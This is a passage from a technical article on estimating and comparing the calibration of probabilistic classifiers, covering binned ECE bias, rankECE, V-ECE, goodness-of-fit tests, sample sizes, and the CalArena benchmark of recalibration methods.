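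Weighting all thresholds equally is also a convention. Few people use thresholds spread evenly over the whole range, and clinicians who accept thresholds from 5% to 40% for ADNEX don't need to know how a classifier performs at 90%. If the relevant range is known, the part of the Murphy curve within that range is more informative than any overall score.

Murphy curves also explain the disagreement between AUC and proper scores for calibrated classifiers. Dimitriadis and colleagues proved that the Murphy curves of two calibrated classifiers cross exactly as often as their ROC curves do. If one ROC curve is above the other everywhere, the classifier with the higher AUC also does better on every proper score. The ROC curves of the two-value and three-value classifiers cross twice, and so do their Murphy curves, at thresholds of about 0.35 and 0.65. The two-value classifier has the lower loss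 between those thresholds, and the three-value classifier has the lower loss outside them. At a threshold of 0.5, for example, the two-value classifier has an error rate of 25%, compared with 36% for the three-value classifier.

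## Estimating calibration error from a finite sample

Calibration error compares each prediction with the event rate among cases given that prediction. The analyst has to estimate these rates, because the test data contain only outcomes of 0 or 1. When a classifier gives nearly every case a different prediction, most predictions have only one outcome to estimate from, and errors in the estimated rates carry over into the calibration error. AUC doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the order of each pair of cases, which can be read directly from the test data.

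### Why every method needs an assumption

Suppose a classifier's predictions all lie between 0.49 and 0.51 and never repeat. If each outcome is a fair coin toss, the calibration error is almost 0. Now suppose each possible prediction has a fixed outcome, assigned at random, so that, for example, every case at 0.4937 is an event and every case at 0.4938 is not. The calibration error is then about 0.5. As long as no prediction repeats, the two kinds of data look identical. Any estimator therefore has the same average for both, and that average is off by at least about 0.25 for at least one of them, however many cases there are. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) state a general result of this kind for squared calibration error in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*.

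Real classifiers are rarely this strange. Two patients with predictions of 0.4937 and 0.4938 very probably have similar risks, and most of the methods below assume something like this. Even so, *V-ECE* proves that no estimator of absolute calibration error is unbiased, even for a classifier that gives 0.5 to every case. That classifier's calibration error is |*f* − 0.5|, where *f* is the event rate, and it has a corner at *f* = 0.5. The expected value of any estimator based on *n* outcomes is a polynomial in *f*, so it cannot have a corner.

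### Binned ECE and its upward bias

Binned ECE assumes that cases with similar predictions have similar event rates:

1. Divide the predictions into bins, usually 10 or 15, with either equal widths or equal numbers of cases.
2. In each bin, calculate the average prediction and the share of events.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two.
4. Average the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the cases.

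With ten bins of equal width, the ten cases fall into three bins, one for each distinct prediction, and the binned ECE is 0.08.

The share of events in a bin differs from the true rate by chance, and step 3 makes every difference positive, so too many events in one bin cannot offset too few in another. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives predictions near 0.5 to 1,000 cases, which an analyst sorts into ten bins of 100. The share of events in each bin has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05. The average size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, so the expected binned ECE is about 0.04, although the true calibration error is 0.

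With *B* equal-sized bins and *n* cases, all with predictions near *p*, the expected value for a calibrated classifier is about

0.8 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)*B*/*n*).

Using 15 bins instead of 10 raises it to 0.049, and using 10,000 cases instead of 1,000 lowers it to 0.013.

The bias shrinks when the classifier really is miscalibrated, because a large true gap rarely changes sign by chance. If every prediction in the example is off by the same amount, the results are:

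| True calibration error | Expected binned ECE |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 |
| 0.02 | 0.043 |
| 0.05 | 0.058 |
| 0.10 | 0.101 |

A developer who reduced the true calibration error from 0.02 to 0 would see almost no change in the estimate. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same pattern in simulations that imitated the outputs of image classifiers. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, and it was smaller when each bin held the same number of predictions than when the bins had equal width.

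To measure the bias for a particular set of predictions, an analyst can replace the real outcomes with coin tosses, as in Gopalan and Hu's simulated world, and calculate the binned ECE a thousand times, with new tosses each time. A real value within the usual range of the simulated ones is not evidence of miscalibration. With 894 cases and ten equal-sized bins, chance alone produces an average binned ECE of at most 0.042, so the 0.091 that Van Calster and colleagues measured for ADNEX reflects a real error.

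### How the choice of bins can change the verdict

Binning can also make calibration error look too small, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. If all ten cases go into one bin, the average prediction is 0.54 and the share of events is 0.5, so the binned ECE falls from 0.08 to 0.04. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that with unlimited data, binning never overstates the calibration error but can understate it severely.

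They also looked for the effect in a recalibrated image classifier, using 25,000 ImageNet test images. With 15 bins, the root-mean-square calibration error seemed to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed it was at least twice that. Finer bins also add noise. For predictions near 0.5 and 25,000 cases, noise alone would produce a root-mean-square error of about 0.012 with 15 bins and 0.032 with 100, so a rise like this is convincing only after subtracting the noise.

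Binned ECE depends on where the bin boundaries fall as well as on the number of bins. In the two-group case, the true probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, and a classifier might predict 0.499 and 0.501 respectively. Ten equal-width bins have a boundary at 0.5, which separates the groups and gives a binned ECE of 0.199. Fifteen bins put both groups in the middle bin, where the errors cancel, and the binned ECE is 0. A second classifier whose predictions are all 0.05 too high would therefore look better calibrated than the first with ten bins but worse with fifteen. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme example, in which the binned ECE is either 0 or about 0.5 depending on whether the number of bins is odd or even. The paper also cites two studies of real classifiers in which the model that seemed better calibrated changed with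 the number of bins.

A poor estimate can also lead to a poor choice of recalibration method. For ten image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues chose among three methods using binned ECE, then chose again using smooth curves fitted to the data. The two choices agreed for only three classifiers. Agreement rose to seven when they replaced binned ECE with an estimator that uses as many equal-sized bins as possible while the event rate still rises from each bin to the next. The fitted curves are themselves estimates, so these counts are only a rough guide.

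### Better bins and smooth curves

The debiased ECE subtracts the expected noise from each bin. It works with squared differences:

debiased squared error = weighted mean of [(average prediction − share of events)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*m* − 1)],

where *s* is the share of events in a bin and *m* the number of cases in it. In the example with 1,000 cases, chance makes the squared difference in each bin 0.0025 on average, and the subtracted term has the same average, so the expected result is 0. For the ten cases the formula gives −0.09, which an analyst would report as 0, meaning that the data show no detectable miscalibration.

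Meteorologists introduced this correction. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of cases it needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, whereas the ordinary estimate needs a number of cases proportional to the number of bins. The correction still assumes that errors don't cancel within a bin. Absolute differences have no equally simple correction, because their bias depends on the unknown true gap.

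Isotonic binning uses the data to choose the bin boundaries. The analyst recalibrates the predictions with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, then averages the absolute differences between the original and recalibrated predictions. This method assumes only that the event rate never falls as the prediction rises, but the algorithm fits some of the noise. For the six cases from the CORP example, the method gives a calibration error of 0.17, although six outcomes can provide little evidence of miscalibration.

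The integrated calibration index, which Peter Austin and Ewout Steyerberg proposed in 2019, replaces the bins with a smooth curve, usually from a local regression of the outcomes on the predictions. The index is the average absolute distance between each prediction and the curve at that point. It assumes that the event rate changes gradually with the prediction. The result also depends on the amount of smoothing, because the curve fits noise if there is too little and misses real bends if there is too much.

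Kernel methods estimate the event rate at each prediction as a weighted average of the outcomes of other cases, with the most weight on those with the closest predictions. The analyst has to choose how quickly the weights fall with distance, much as a user of binned ECE has to choose the bin width.

### Distance from calibration

Another approach is to measure something easier to estimate. Błasiok and colleagues define the distance from calibration as the smallest average change in the predictions that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the two-group case with predictions of 0.499 and 0.501, changing both to 0.5 is enough, so the distance is 0.001, although the calibration error is 0.199. Tiny changes in the predictions change this distance only slightly.

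The distance is hard to calculate exactly because it depends on which cases an altered classifier could treat differently. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that calculating it exactly is NP-hard in general, and that the number of cases needed to estimate it grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs.

Smooth calibration error is a practical substitute. It adds a rule to the betting interpretation of calibration error: the gambler's stake may change only gradually with the price, so that stakes at 0.499 and 0.501 can differ by at most 0.002 of a ticket. Formally, smooth calibration error is the largest value of

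E[*h*(prediction) × (outcome − prediction)]

over all functions *h* that stay between −1 and 1 and have a slope no steeper than 1. For the two groups it is only 0.0002. For the ten cases, the best stakes are to sell 1 ticket at 0.9 and 0.3 of a ticket at 0.2, for an average profit of 0.054, compared with 0.08 without the rule.

An analyst can calculate the smooth calibration error, *s*, efficiently. Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, note that the error in estimating it from *n* test cases shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. Gradual adjustments to the predictions can lower the Brier score by at least *s*² and at most 2*s*. For the ten cases, this range is 0.003 to 0.108, and recalibration lowers the score by 0.01.

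In exchange for this stability, smooth calibration error measures the distance from calibration less precisely. It is never more than twice the distance, but it can be as small as a constant times the square of the distance. Błasiok and colleagues proved that no measure based only on predictions and outcomes can do fundamentally better. They recommend that people who must use binned ECE shift all the bin boundaries together by a random amount and add the average bin width to the result. The sum is an upper bound on the distance, but with ten bins the added width is 0.1, which is more than most classifiers' calibration error.

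Smooth ECE, a later method by Błasiok and Nakkiran, averages the differences between outcomes and predictions over neighbouring predictions, then integrates the absolute value of the result. It sets the width of the smoothing automatically.

### rankECE: comparing neighbours

Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE has no bins or smoothing to choose. The analyst sorts the cases by prediction, subtracts each prediction from its outcome, multiplies each difference by the next one in the list and divides the sum of the products by the number of cases:

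rankECE = (1/*n*) × Σ (*y*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)(*y*ᵢ₊₁ − *x*ᵢ₊₁).

If two neighbours have the same prediction *x* and event rate *f*, the expected product is (*f* − *x*)², so rankECE estimates the squared calibration error. For a calibrated classifier, the products average zero, so the estimate has no upward bias. In the six cases, the differences are −0.1, 0.8, −0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.9, and rankECE is −0.09, which again means no detectable miscalibration.

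The expected value is never above the true squared calibration error, and is below it by at most (*V* + 1)/*n*, where *V* is the total amount that the gap between event rate and prediction rises and falls over the range of predictions. The method therefore assumes that this gap does not rise and fall too much for the number of cases. The standard version also assumes that no two predictions are equal.

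Chatterjee and Barber compared rankECE with binned estimates of the squared error on simulated curves and on four language models that classify product reviews. Estimates with ten bins missed rapid swings in the event rate, while estimates with one bin for every 20 cases stayed too high however many cases there were. On average, rankECE was closer to the truth than the binned estimates.

But these averages over 100 repetitions measure bias, not how much a single estimate varies. For a calibrated classifier with 1,000 predictions near 0.5, Chatterjee and Barber's formula gives rankECE a standard error of 0.008, compared with about 0.001 for the debiased ECE with ten bins. If a classifier's predictions are off by 0.09, its squared calibration error is also about 0.008, so rankECE would often fail to distinguish it from a calibrated classifier. RankECE is most useful when there are many cases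 and the calibration curve is irregular.

### V-ECE: profit on held-out cases

*V-ECE* estimates calibration error from how much recalibration lowers a loss on held-out cases. The method can measure absolute error as well as squared error because it uses a different score for each prediction. For two classes, the procedure is simple:

1. Split the test cases into five parts.
2. Fit a recalibration function to four parts and apply it to the fifth.
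3. For each case in the fifth part, record outcome minus prediction if the function raised the prediction, and prediction minus outcome if it lowered it.
4. Repeat for the other parts and average all the recorded values.

V-ECE is the profit of a gambler who uses four fifths of the cases to learn which predictions are too low or too high, then bets on the rest. Suppose the event rate is 0.75 among cases with a prediction of 0.9. The gambler earns an average of 0.15 per case if the learned function lowers 0.9, whether to 0.89 or to 0.5, and loses an average of 0.15 if the function raises it. On average, V-ECE therefore cannot exceed the true calibration error, and it falls short only where the function moves predictions in the wrong direction. These mistakes are most likely where predictions are nearly right, which is also where they reduce V-ECE least.

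V-ECE assumes that the recalibration function can learn from the data which direction to correct each prediction. By default, it first multiplies the log-odds of every prediction by one constant and then corrects the result with an ensemble of decision trees. For squared error, the estimate is the drop in the Brier score after recalibration, so the function must get both the direction and the size of each correction right. V-ECE can also report the error from overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

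### The V-ECE benchmark

The V-ECE study compared estimators on classifiers with a known calibration error. The researchers started with the predictions of eight kinds of model on 22 two-class and 21 multiclass data sets, a total of 176 binary and 168 multiclass classifiers. For each classifier, they fitted TabICLv2, a pretrained model for tabular data, on a separate set of labelled cases to predict the outcome from the classifier's predictions. They treated its output as the true event rate at each prediction and drew new labels for the test cases from these rates, three times per classifier. The test sets contained between 915 and 10,177 cases.

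The median true error was 0.012 for the binary classifiers and 0.057 for the multiclass ones, where the error is a sum over the classes. These were some of the results for absolute error with two classes:

| Estimator | Median ratio of estimate to truth | Share of draws too high | Total error relative to total true calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-ECE (default) | 0.84 | 27% | 22% |
| Binned ECE, equal-sized bins | 1.21 | 75% | 28% |
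| Binned ECE, equal-width bins | 1.33 | 88% | 34% |
| Isotonic bins | 1.40 | 93% | 34% |
| Smooth ECE | 1.43 | 87% | 37% |
| Kernel estimate | 2.20 | 97% | 88% |

According to the article's main text, most estimators fitted on the evaluation points were too high in 69% to 98% of draws, and versions of V-ECE were too high in 13% to 34%. In the appendix's detailed results, which the table above uses, the first range is 72% to 98%, with one exception at 41%, and the second is 6% to 27%. The text and appendix also differ on whether V-ECE is significantly more accurate than binned ECE with equal-sized bins. The exact figures are therefore unclear, although the direction of the errors is clear in both versions.

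With two classes, V-ECE has a modest advantage over equal-sized bins. With more classes, the only competing method was a kernel estimate, and V-ECE's advantage was much larger. The kernel estimate was too high in nearly every draw, and its total error was 111% of the true calibration error, compared with 26% for V-ECE. For squared error with two classes, the much simpler debiased ECE did about as well as V-ECE, with a total error of 25% for each. The debiased ECE's median estimate was 0.97 times the true value, compared with 0.48 for V-ECE.

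Estimators that overestimate calibration error can still be useful for comparing classifiers. When the researchers ranked the eight models on each two-class data set by absolute calibration error, the binned ECE with equal-width bins had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with the true order, compared with 0.66 for V-ECE. If an estimator is too high by a similar amount for all eight models, their order doesn't change.

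The benchmark has several limitations. TabICLv2's event rates include estimation errors, which may make the calibration curves rougher, and so harder to recover, than real ones. All the data are tabular, so the results may not hold for images or text. Many of the binary classifiers were already well calibrated, and small calibration errors are the hardest to estimate. Models trained on the same data set are not independent, which makes the significance tests less reliable. Smooth ECE was at a particular disadvantage because it is designed to measure distance from calibration, while the benchmark used absolute calibration error as the true value.

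### Tests of perfect calibration

Statisticians have also long tested whether chance alone could explain the mismatch between predictions and outcomes. Three tests are especially common.

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test sorts the cases into groups, usually ten, by predicted probability. For each group, it divides the squared difference between the observed and expected numbers of events by *m*·*p*(1 − *p*), where *m* is the number of cases and *p* their average prediction. If the model is right, the sum of these values approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. The distribution has as many degrees of freedom as there are groups when the test uses held-out data, and two fewer when it uses the data the model was fitted to.

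Cox's test fits the logistic regression that gives the calibration slope and tests whether the constant is 0 and the slope is 1. Like the calibration intercept and slope, it can miss a calibration curve that bends around the diagonal.

Spiegelhalter's test compares the Brier score with the value expected if every predicted probability were correct. For the ten cases, the expected score is 0.15 and the actual score is 0.21. The standard error is 0.068, so the difference is 0.88 standard errors. Errors can offset each other in this test. If a classifier predicts 0.2 and 0.8 equally often and both are too high by 0.1, its expected Brier score is the same as if both predictions were calibrated.

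| Test | Statistic for the ten cases | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Hosmer–Lemeshow, three groups | 1.06 | 0.79 |
| Cox | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Spiegelhalter | 0.88 | 0.38 |

None of the tests rejects calibration, but with ten cases they would miss all but enormous errors. (The *p*-values are also rough, because they rely on approximations for large samples.)

A *p*-value depends on both the size of the calibration error and the number of cases. Suppose every prediction is near 0.5 and too high by 0.01, which would rarely matter to a user. A simple test of the average error at the 5% level would detect this about 10% of the time with 1,000 cases and almost always with 100,000. A classifier with a high *p*-value may therefore still be miscalibrated, and a low *p*-value can result from errors too small to affect decisions. Since hardly any real classifier is perfectly calibrated, an estimate of the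 error with an interval is usually more informative than a *p*-value.

Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers*, compared about 25 tests in simulations with 200 to 5,000 cases and 10,000 repetitions of each scenario. The data were sparse, meaning that almost every case had a unique combination of inputs. In the sparsest scenarios, the textbook Pearson and deviance tests rejected correct models far more often than the intended 5%. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test stayed close to 5%, but it was worse than several less familiar tests at detecting a missing squared term or interaction. Spiegelhalter's test almost never rejected a correct model, but it also missed real problems. Cox's test, which they call the unreliability index, had essentially no power to detect problems.

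The results for Cox's and Spiegelhalter's tests are probably a poor guide to how the tests perform on held-out data, because Ebrahim and El-Kotory applied them to the same data they used to fit each model. Logistic regression forces the calibration intercept to 0 and the slope to 1 on those data, so Cox's test cannot detect miscalibration there. Fitting also removes much of the chance variation that Spiegelhalter's formula allows for, which would explain why his test raised no false alarms. On held-out data, Cox's test is well suited to detecting overfitting.

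Ebrahim and El-Kotory's real example used records of 188 births, 58 of them with low birth weight. Their model left out two interactions that earlier researchers had identified. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test gave a *p*-value of 0.26 and Spiegelhalter's test 0.87, and only two of the ten tests they list rejected the model. They recommend also using a calibration plot, because a smooth curve showed waves around the diagonal that disappeared when they included the interactions. The advice is sound, but a curve based on 58 events could easily show waves by chance. A missing interaction also need not affect moderate calibration, since errors for different kinds of patients can cancel out among those with the same prediction.

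### How many cases a precise estimate needs

The number of cases needed depends on which aspect of calibration is being measured. The table gives approximate requirements, calculated from standard formulas for the sampling error of a proportion. "Within" refers to a 95% interval.

| Aim | Base rate and predictions near 0.5 | Base rate and predictions near 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed-to-expected ratio within about 10% | 420 cases (210 events) | 3,800 cases (380 events) |
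| Event rate at one level of prediction within 0.05 | 380 cases at that level | 140 cases at that level |
| Upward bias of binned ECE below 0.01, with ten equal-sized bins | 16,000 cases (8,000 events) | 5,700 cases (570 events) |

A few hundred events are therefore enough to check whether predictions are too high or too low on average, but measuring a small calibration error takes thousands of cases. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues set a minimum of 200 events and 200 non-events for a flexible curve. With a sample of that size, ten equal-sized bins and all predictions near 0.5, a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an expected binned ECE of 0.06.

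For rare events, the number of events matters more than the number of cases. At a base rate of 1%, a bias of 0.01 would be as large as the predictions. Keeping the bias to a tenth of the base rate requires about 63,000 cases, including 630 events. Checking calibration separately in several groups requires this many cases in each group.

With fewer cases, analysts can still measure calibration, but in less detail. They can estimate the calibration intercept and slope much more precisely than the event rate at every prediction, because each is a single number estimated from all the cases. If they also need a binned ECE, reporting the number of bins, how they were formed and the ECE expected from chance alone helps readers interpret it.

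## Comparing classifiers on benchmark data sets

Even a very large test set shows only how classifiers compare on one problem. To compare them more generally, researchers use benchmark data sets, which are real labelled data sets that a research community shares for comparing methods. They fit the same classifiers to dozens of data sets and combine the results. Their choices at each step can change which classifier ranks first.

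### Choosing data sets, splitting and tuning

*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for small and medium-sized tables of data, kept only 51 of 1,053 available data sets. It tested 16 kinds of model in about 25 million runs, which took some 15 years of computing time. Of the 51 tasks, *Position* (2026) counts 30 with two classes, 8 with more than two, and 13 that predict a quantity.

An older collection, TabRepo, stores the predictions of standard models so that other researchers need not refit them. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, describe how the predictions for each data set came about:

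1. Divide the cases into ten parts and set one aside as the test set.
2. Divide the rest into eight parts, and fit the model eight times, each time predicting the part left out. Together these predictions form the validation set.
3. Do this for the model's default settings and for 200 random ones, and keep the settings with the best validation score.
4. Measure the chosen model on the test set.
5. Repeat with two other parts as the test set.

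The test set therefore plays no part in choosing the settings. TabArena's nested cross-validation follows the same principle.

Both projects use AUC for two-class tasks and log loss for tasks with more classes. Since 30 of TabArena's 51 tasks have two classes, a classifier can do well on the leaderboard even if many of its probabilities are badly calibrated.

### How far the measures agree

Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Modroiu (2009), in *An experimental comparison of performance measures for classification*, studied early on how much the choice of measure matters. They applied six learning algorithms to 30 data sets, scored the results with 18 measures, and calculated the rank correlation between each pair of measures within each data set. These are some of the averages:

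| Measures | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and Brier score | 0.88 |
| AUC and Brier score | 0.81 |
| Accuracy and AUC | 0.70 |
| Brier score and log loss | 0.63 |
| AUC and each of two calibration measures | 0.45 and 0.48 |
| The two calibration measures | 0.29 |

Someone who chooses a classifier by AUC will often miss the best calibrated one. The two calibration measures agreed even less with each other than with AUC. They group the predictions differently, but noise probably also contributed to the disagreement. The smallest data set had 80 cases, which left 16 for each test fold.

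### Combining results across data sets

Suppose three classifiers have the following AUCs on four data sets:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data set 1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Data set 2 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Data set 3 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Data set 4 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Mean AUC | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Mean rank | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| Win rate | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.13 |

Classifier A is last by mean AUC but first by mean rank. Using ranks prevents one unusual data set from dominating the result, but a difference in AUC of 0.01 then counts the same as one of 0.20. The win rate is the share of competitors that a classifier beats, averaged over data sets. Without ties, it equals (*m* − mean rank)/(*m* − 1) for *m* classifiers, so it adds no information to the mean rank.

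Elo ratings, which come from chess, also use only wins and losses. The analyst treats each data set as a round of matches and finds the ratings *R* that best fit the results under the formula

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

TabArena ranks its models by Elo rating. A lead of 147 points corresponds to a 70% chance of beating the lower-rated model. Neither a win rate nor an Elo rating shows whether the winner was better by enough to matter to a user.

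The number of results in a benchmark can also overstate the evidence. Berta and colleagues had 1,365 results, from seven models and three test sets on each of 65 data sets. But the 21 results from one data set tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them were 0.5, the 1,365 results would be about as informative as 124 independent ones, and an analyst who ignored this would report intervals less than a third as wide as they should be. Someone choosing a method for a new problem wants to know how it does on new data sets, so the data set is the proper unit of sampling.

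Berta and colleagues therefore averaged the results within each data set and followed a procedure that Janez Demšar recommended in 2006. The Friedman test first checks whether the methods' mean ranks differ more than chance would explain. If they do, the Nemenyi test gives the smallest difference between two mean ranks that counts as significant. For five methods, this difference is about 1.1 with 30 data sets and 2.2 with 8.

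### Recalibration methods

The largest benchmarks of calibration compare recalibration methods rather than classifiers. The classifier stays fixed, and each method learns a function from its old probabilities to new ones. The ten cases show how some common methods differ when they learn from those same cases:

| Method | 0.2 becomes | 0.5 becomes | 0.9 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
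| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Histogram binning | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Platt scaling on log-odds is the same regression that gives the calibration slope. It multiplies the log-odds of each prediction by one number and adds another. Temperature scaling only divides the log-odds by the temperature, which is 1.69 here. It can correct overconfidence or underconfidence, but it leaves a prediction of 0.5 unchanged.

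The popular software package scikit-learn applies Platt's curve to the probabilities instead of their log-odds. No choice of the curve's parameters then leaves every probability unchanged, so the method distorts the predictions of a classifier that was already calibrated.

Isotonic regression uses the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which produces a rising series of steps. Histogram binning replaces each prediction with the share of events in its bin. The two methods give the same results here only because each distinct prediction has its own bin and the shares already rise with the predictions. Centred isotonic regression joins the middles of the steps with straight lines, and spline calibration fits a smooth curve with a penalty for bending.

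Other methods make Platt's curve more flexible. Beta calibration gives log *p* and log(1 − *p*) separate coefficients, so the correction can differ near 0 and near 1. Quadratic scaling adds a term for the square of the log-odds. Berta and colleagues show that if a classifier's log-odds follow normal distributions among events and among non-events, Platt scaling is the right correction only when the two distributions have the same variance; otherwise the squared term is needed.

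Venn–Abers calibration fits isotonic regression twice for each new case, once counting the case as a non-event and once as an event. It combines the two resulting probabilities, *p*₀ and *p*₁, into *p*₁/(1 − *p*₀ + *p*₁). If *p*₀ is 0.70 and *p*₁ is 0.80, the calibrated probability is 0.73.

With more than two classes, temperature scaling still has one parameter. Vector scaling has two for each class. Matrix scaling also lets the probability of one class affect the correction for another, which takes 110 parameters for ten classes and more than a million for a thousand. Structured matrix scaling, Berta and colleagues' own method, adds penalties that keep most of these parameters small when there are few cases to learn from. Another approach recalibrates each class against all the others with a two-class method, then rescales the resulting probabilities to add up to 1.

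### CalArena

In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) compared 19 recalibration methods for two-class problems and 19 for multiclass problems on nearly 2,000 pairs of a data set and a classifier (1,791 by the counts in their summary). The classical tabular models came from TabRepo and included logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The newer tabular models came from TabArena and were mostly foundation models pretrained on many other tables. The rest were image classifiers. They fitted each recalibration method to a classifier's validation predictions and evaluated it on the test predictions.

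The researchers ranked recalibration methods by how much each lowered the Brier score. Recalibration can't lower the refinement error, so if the expected score falls, calibration must have improved. Discarding information raises the refinement error, so a method that does this is penalized. The researchers conclude that they can compare recalibration methods without estimating calibration error.

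If we treat the ten cases as a whole population, isotonic regression makes the predictions perfectly calibrated and lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.20. A method that changed the predictions of 0.5 and 0.9 to the joint event rate of those six cases, 0.67, and the other predictions to 0.25 would also be perfectly calibrated, but its score would be 0.208. This method would remove as much miscalibration as isotonic regression, but it would lose most of the improvement in the Brier score because it merges two groups with different event rates.

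The best method in each part of the benchmark lowered the Brier score by these amounts on average, with 95% margins:

| Models and task | Data sets | Pairs | Largest average improvement | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical tabular, two classes | 104 | 832 | 0.0036 ± 0.0039 | Quadratic |
| Newer tabular, two classes | 30 | 314 | 0.0025 ± 0.0047 | Quadratic |
| Vision, two classes | 3 | 13 | 0.0348 ± 0.0165 | Venn–Abers |
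| Classical tabular, multiclass | 65 | 520 | 0.0065 ± 0.0064 | CatBoost |
| Newer tabular, multiclass | 8 | 84 | 0.0003 ± 0.0005 | Spline |
| Vision, multiclass | 6 | 20 | 0.0517 ± 0.0182 | Structured matrix |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 1 | 8 | 0.0042 ± 0.0024 | Ensemble temperature |

(CatBoost is a boosted-tree classifier, used here to learn the recalibration function. Ensemble temperature scaling averages the original, temperature-scaled and uniform probabilities.)

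Recalibration clearly helped most image classifiers. For tabular models, the conclusion depends on whether one compares win rates or average improvements. In two-class tasks, the best recalibration method for classical models had a win rate of about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for leaving the predictions unchanged. For newer models, three methods had win rates above 0.7, and the unchanged predictions were below 0.5. By win rate, then, recalibration hardly helped the classical models and helped the newer ones more consistently. But the average improvement was slightly larger for the classical models, and neither average is clearly different from zero. A few badly calibrated classifiers may account for much of the classical models' average improvement. In multiclass tasks, the newer models gained almost nothing.

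The margins of error for the vision tasks and the newer multiclass models are also too narrow, since the researchers treated pairs as independent because there were so few data sets. Thirteen pairs from three data sets are weak evidence about image classification in general.

Quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on log-odds and beta calibration had the highest average win rates on two-class problems, and structured matrix scaling had the highest on problems with more classes. Ordinary matrix scaling has as many parameters as the structured version, but it worsened the Brier score by 0.10 on the multiclass vision tasks. The structured version does better because its penalties prevent overfitting.

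### Why binning looked better than it was

Berta and colleagues also recorded how much each method lowered the binned ECE. On the classical two-class tasks, the two measures gave very different rankings:

| Method | Improvement in binned ECE | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram, equal-sized bins | 0.0244 | −0.0044 |
| Bayesian average of binnings | 0.0242 | 0.0010 |
| Platt scaling, then binning | 0.0226 | −0.0032 |
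| Isotonic regression | 0.0181 | 0.0023 |
| Spline | 0.0103 | 0.0035 |
| Quadratic scaling | 0.0092 | 0.0036 |

The histogram with equal-sized bins had the best binned ECE and the worst Brier score. Its predictions take at most ten values, so they fill at most ten of the 15 bins used to measure ECE, and chance inflates the measured error less. Binned ECE also doesn't measure the loss of the information that the histogram discards.

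In an extreme case, recalibrating each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with this histogram lowered the binned ECE for the top class by 0.028, but accuracy fell by 74 percentage points. If each class makes up 0.1% of the images and the highest of ten bins holds 10% of them, then at most 1% of the images in that bin belong to the class. For a typical image, about a hundred classes are tied near 1%. The classifier is then almost always wrong, but it looks well calibrated because it gives its chosen class a probability of about 1%.

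Berta and colleagues conclude that smooth functions work better than step functions. This holds for tabular data, where centred isotonic regression usually beat ordinary isotonic regression, but on the vision tasks the ordinary version lowered the average Brier score slightly more. Step functions can also worsen log loss, because they can produce probabilities of 0 or 1. On the classical two-class tasks, isotonic regression improved the Brier score but raised the average log loss by 0.16.

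### Where the Brier argument stops

The improvement in Brier score shows which method improved a given classifier's predictions more, but not how well calibrated the classifier is afterwards. An improvement of zero could mean that the predictions were already calibrated, that the method couldn't represent the necessary correction, or that it reduced calibration error but lost an equal amount of information. An analyst needs a calibration plot or an estimate of calibration error to distinguish these cases, or to tell a doctor how far off a predicted probability of 10% is likely to be.

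The improvement also cannot be used to rank different classifiers by calibration. If recalibration lowers one classifier's score by 0.03 and another's by 0.01, the first was probably worse calibrated before, but either could be better calibrated afterwards. The argument also concerns expected scores, so a lower score on a small test set may be due to chance. Berta and colleagues accept that estimating calibration error is an open problem in general, and that the ranking might change for someone who cares only about the top class.

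### What tuning on AUC does to calibration

Because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, tuning on it can't distinguish settings that rank the cases equally well but differ in calibration. Suppose one combination of settings gives an AUC of 0.850 and a calibration error of 0.10, and another gives 0.848 and 0.01. Tuning on AUC selects the first. That may be the right choice if someone will recalibrate the classifier, but the second is better for someone who will use the probabilities as they are. Many classifiers tuned on AUC are still reasonably calibrated, because the tuning doesn't favour poor calibration and training usually minimizes log loss.

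CalArena provides only indirect evidence on whether tuning on AUC harms calibration, because Berta and colleagues didn't tune the same classifier on both AUC and log loss. They chose settings by AUC for two-class tasks and by log loss for multiclass tasks. If tuning on AUC did much harm, recalibration should help more in the two-class tasks. For newer tabular models, the best recalibration method lowered log loss by 0.014 in two-class tasks and by 0.001 in multiclass tasks, as expected if tuning on AUC did harm. For classical models, the reductions were 0.018 and 0.022, a slight difference in the opposite direction. The two groups of tasks also differ in their data sets and number of classes, so the size of the effect remains unknown.

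### Twenty-one classifiers on 30 tasks

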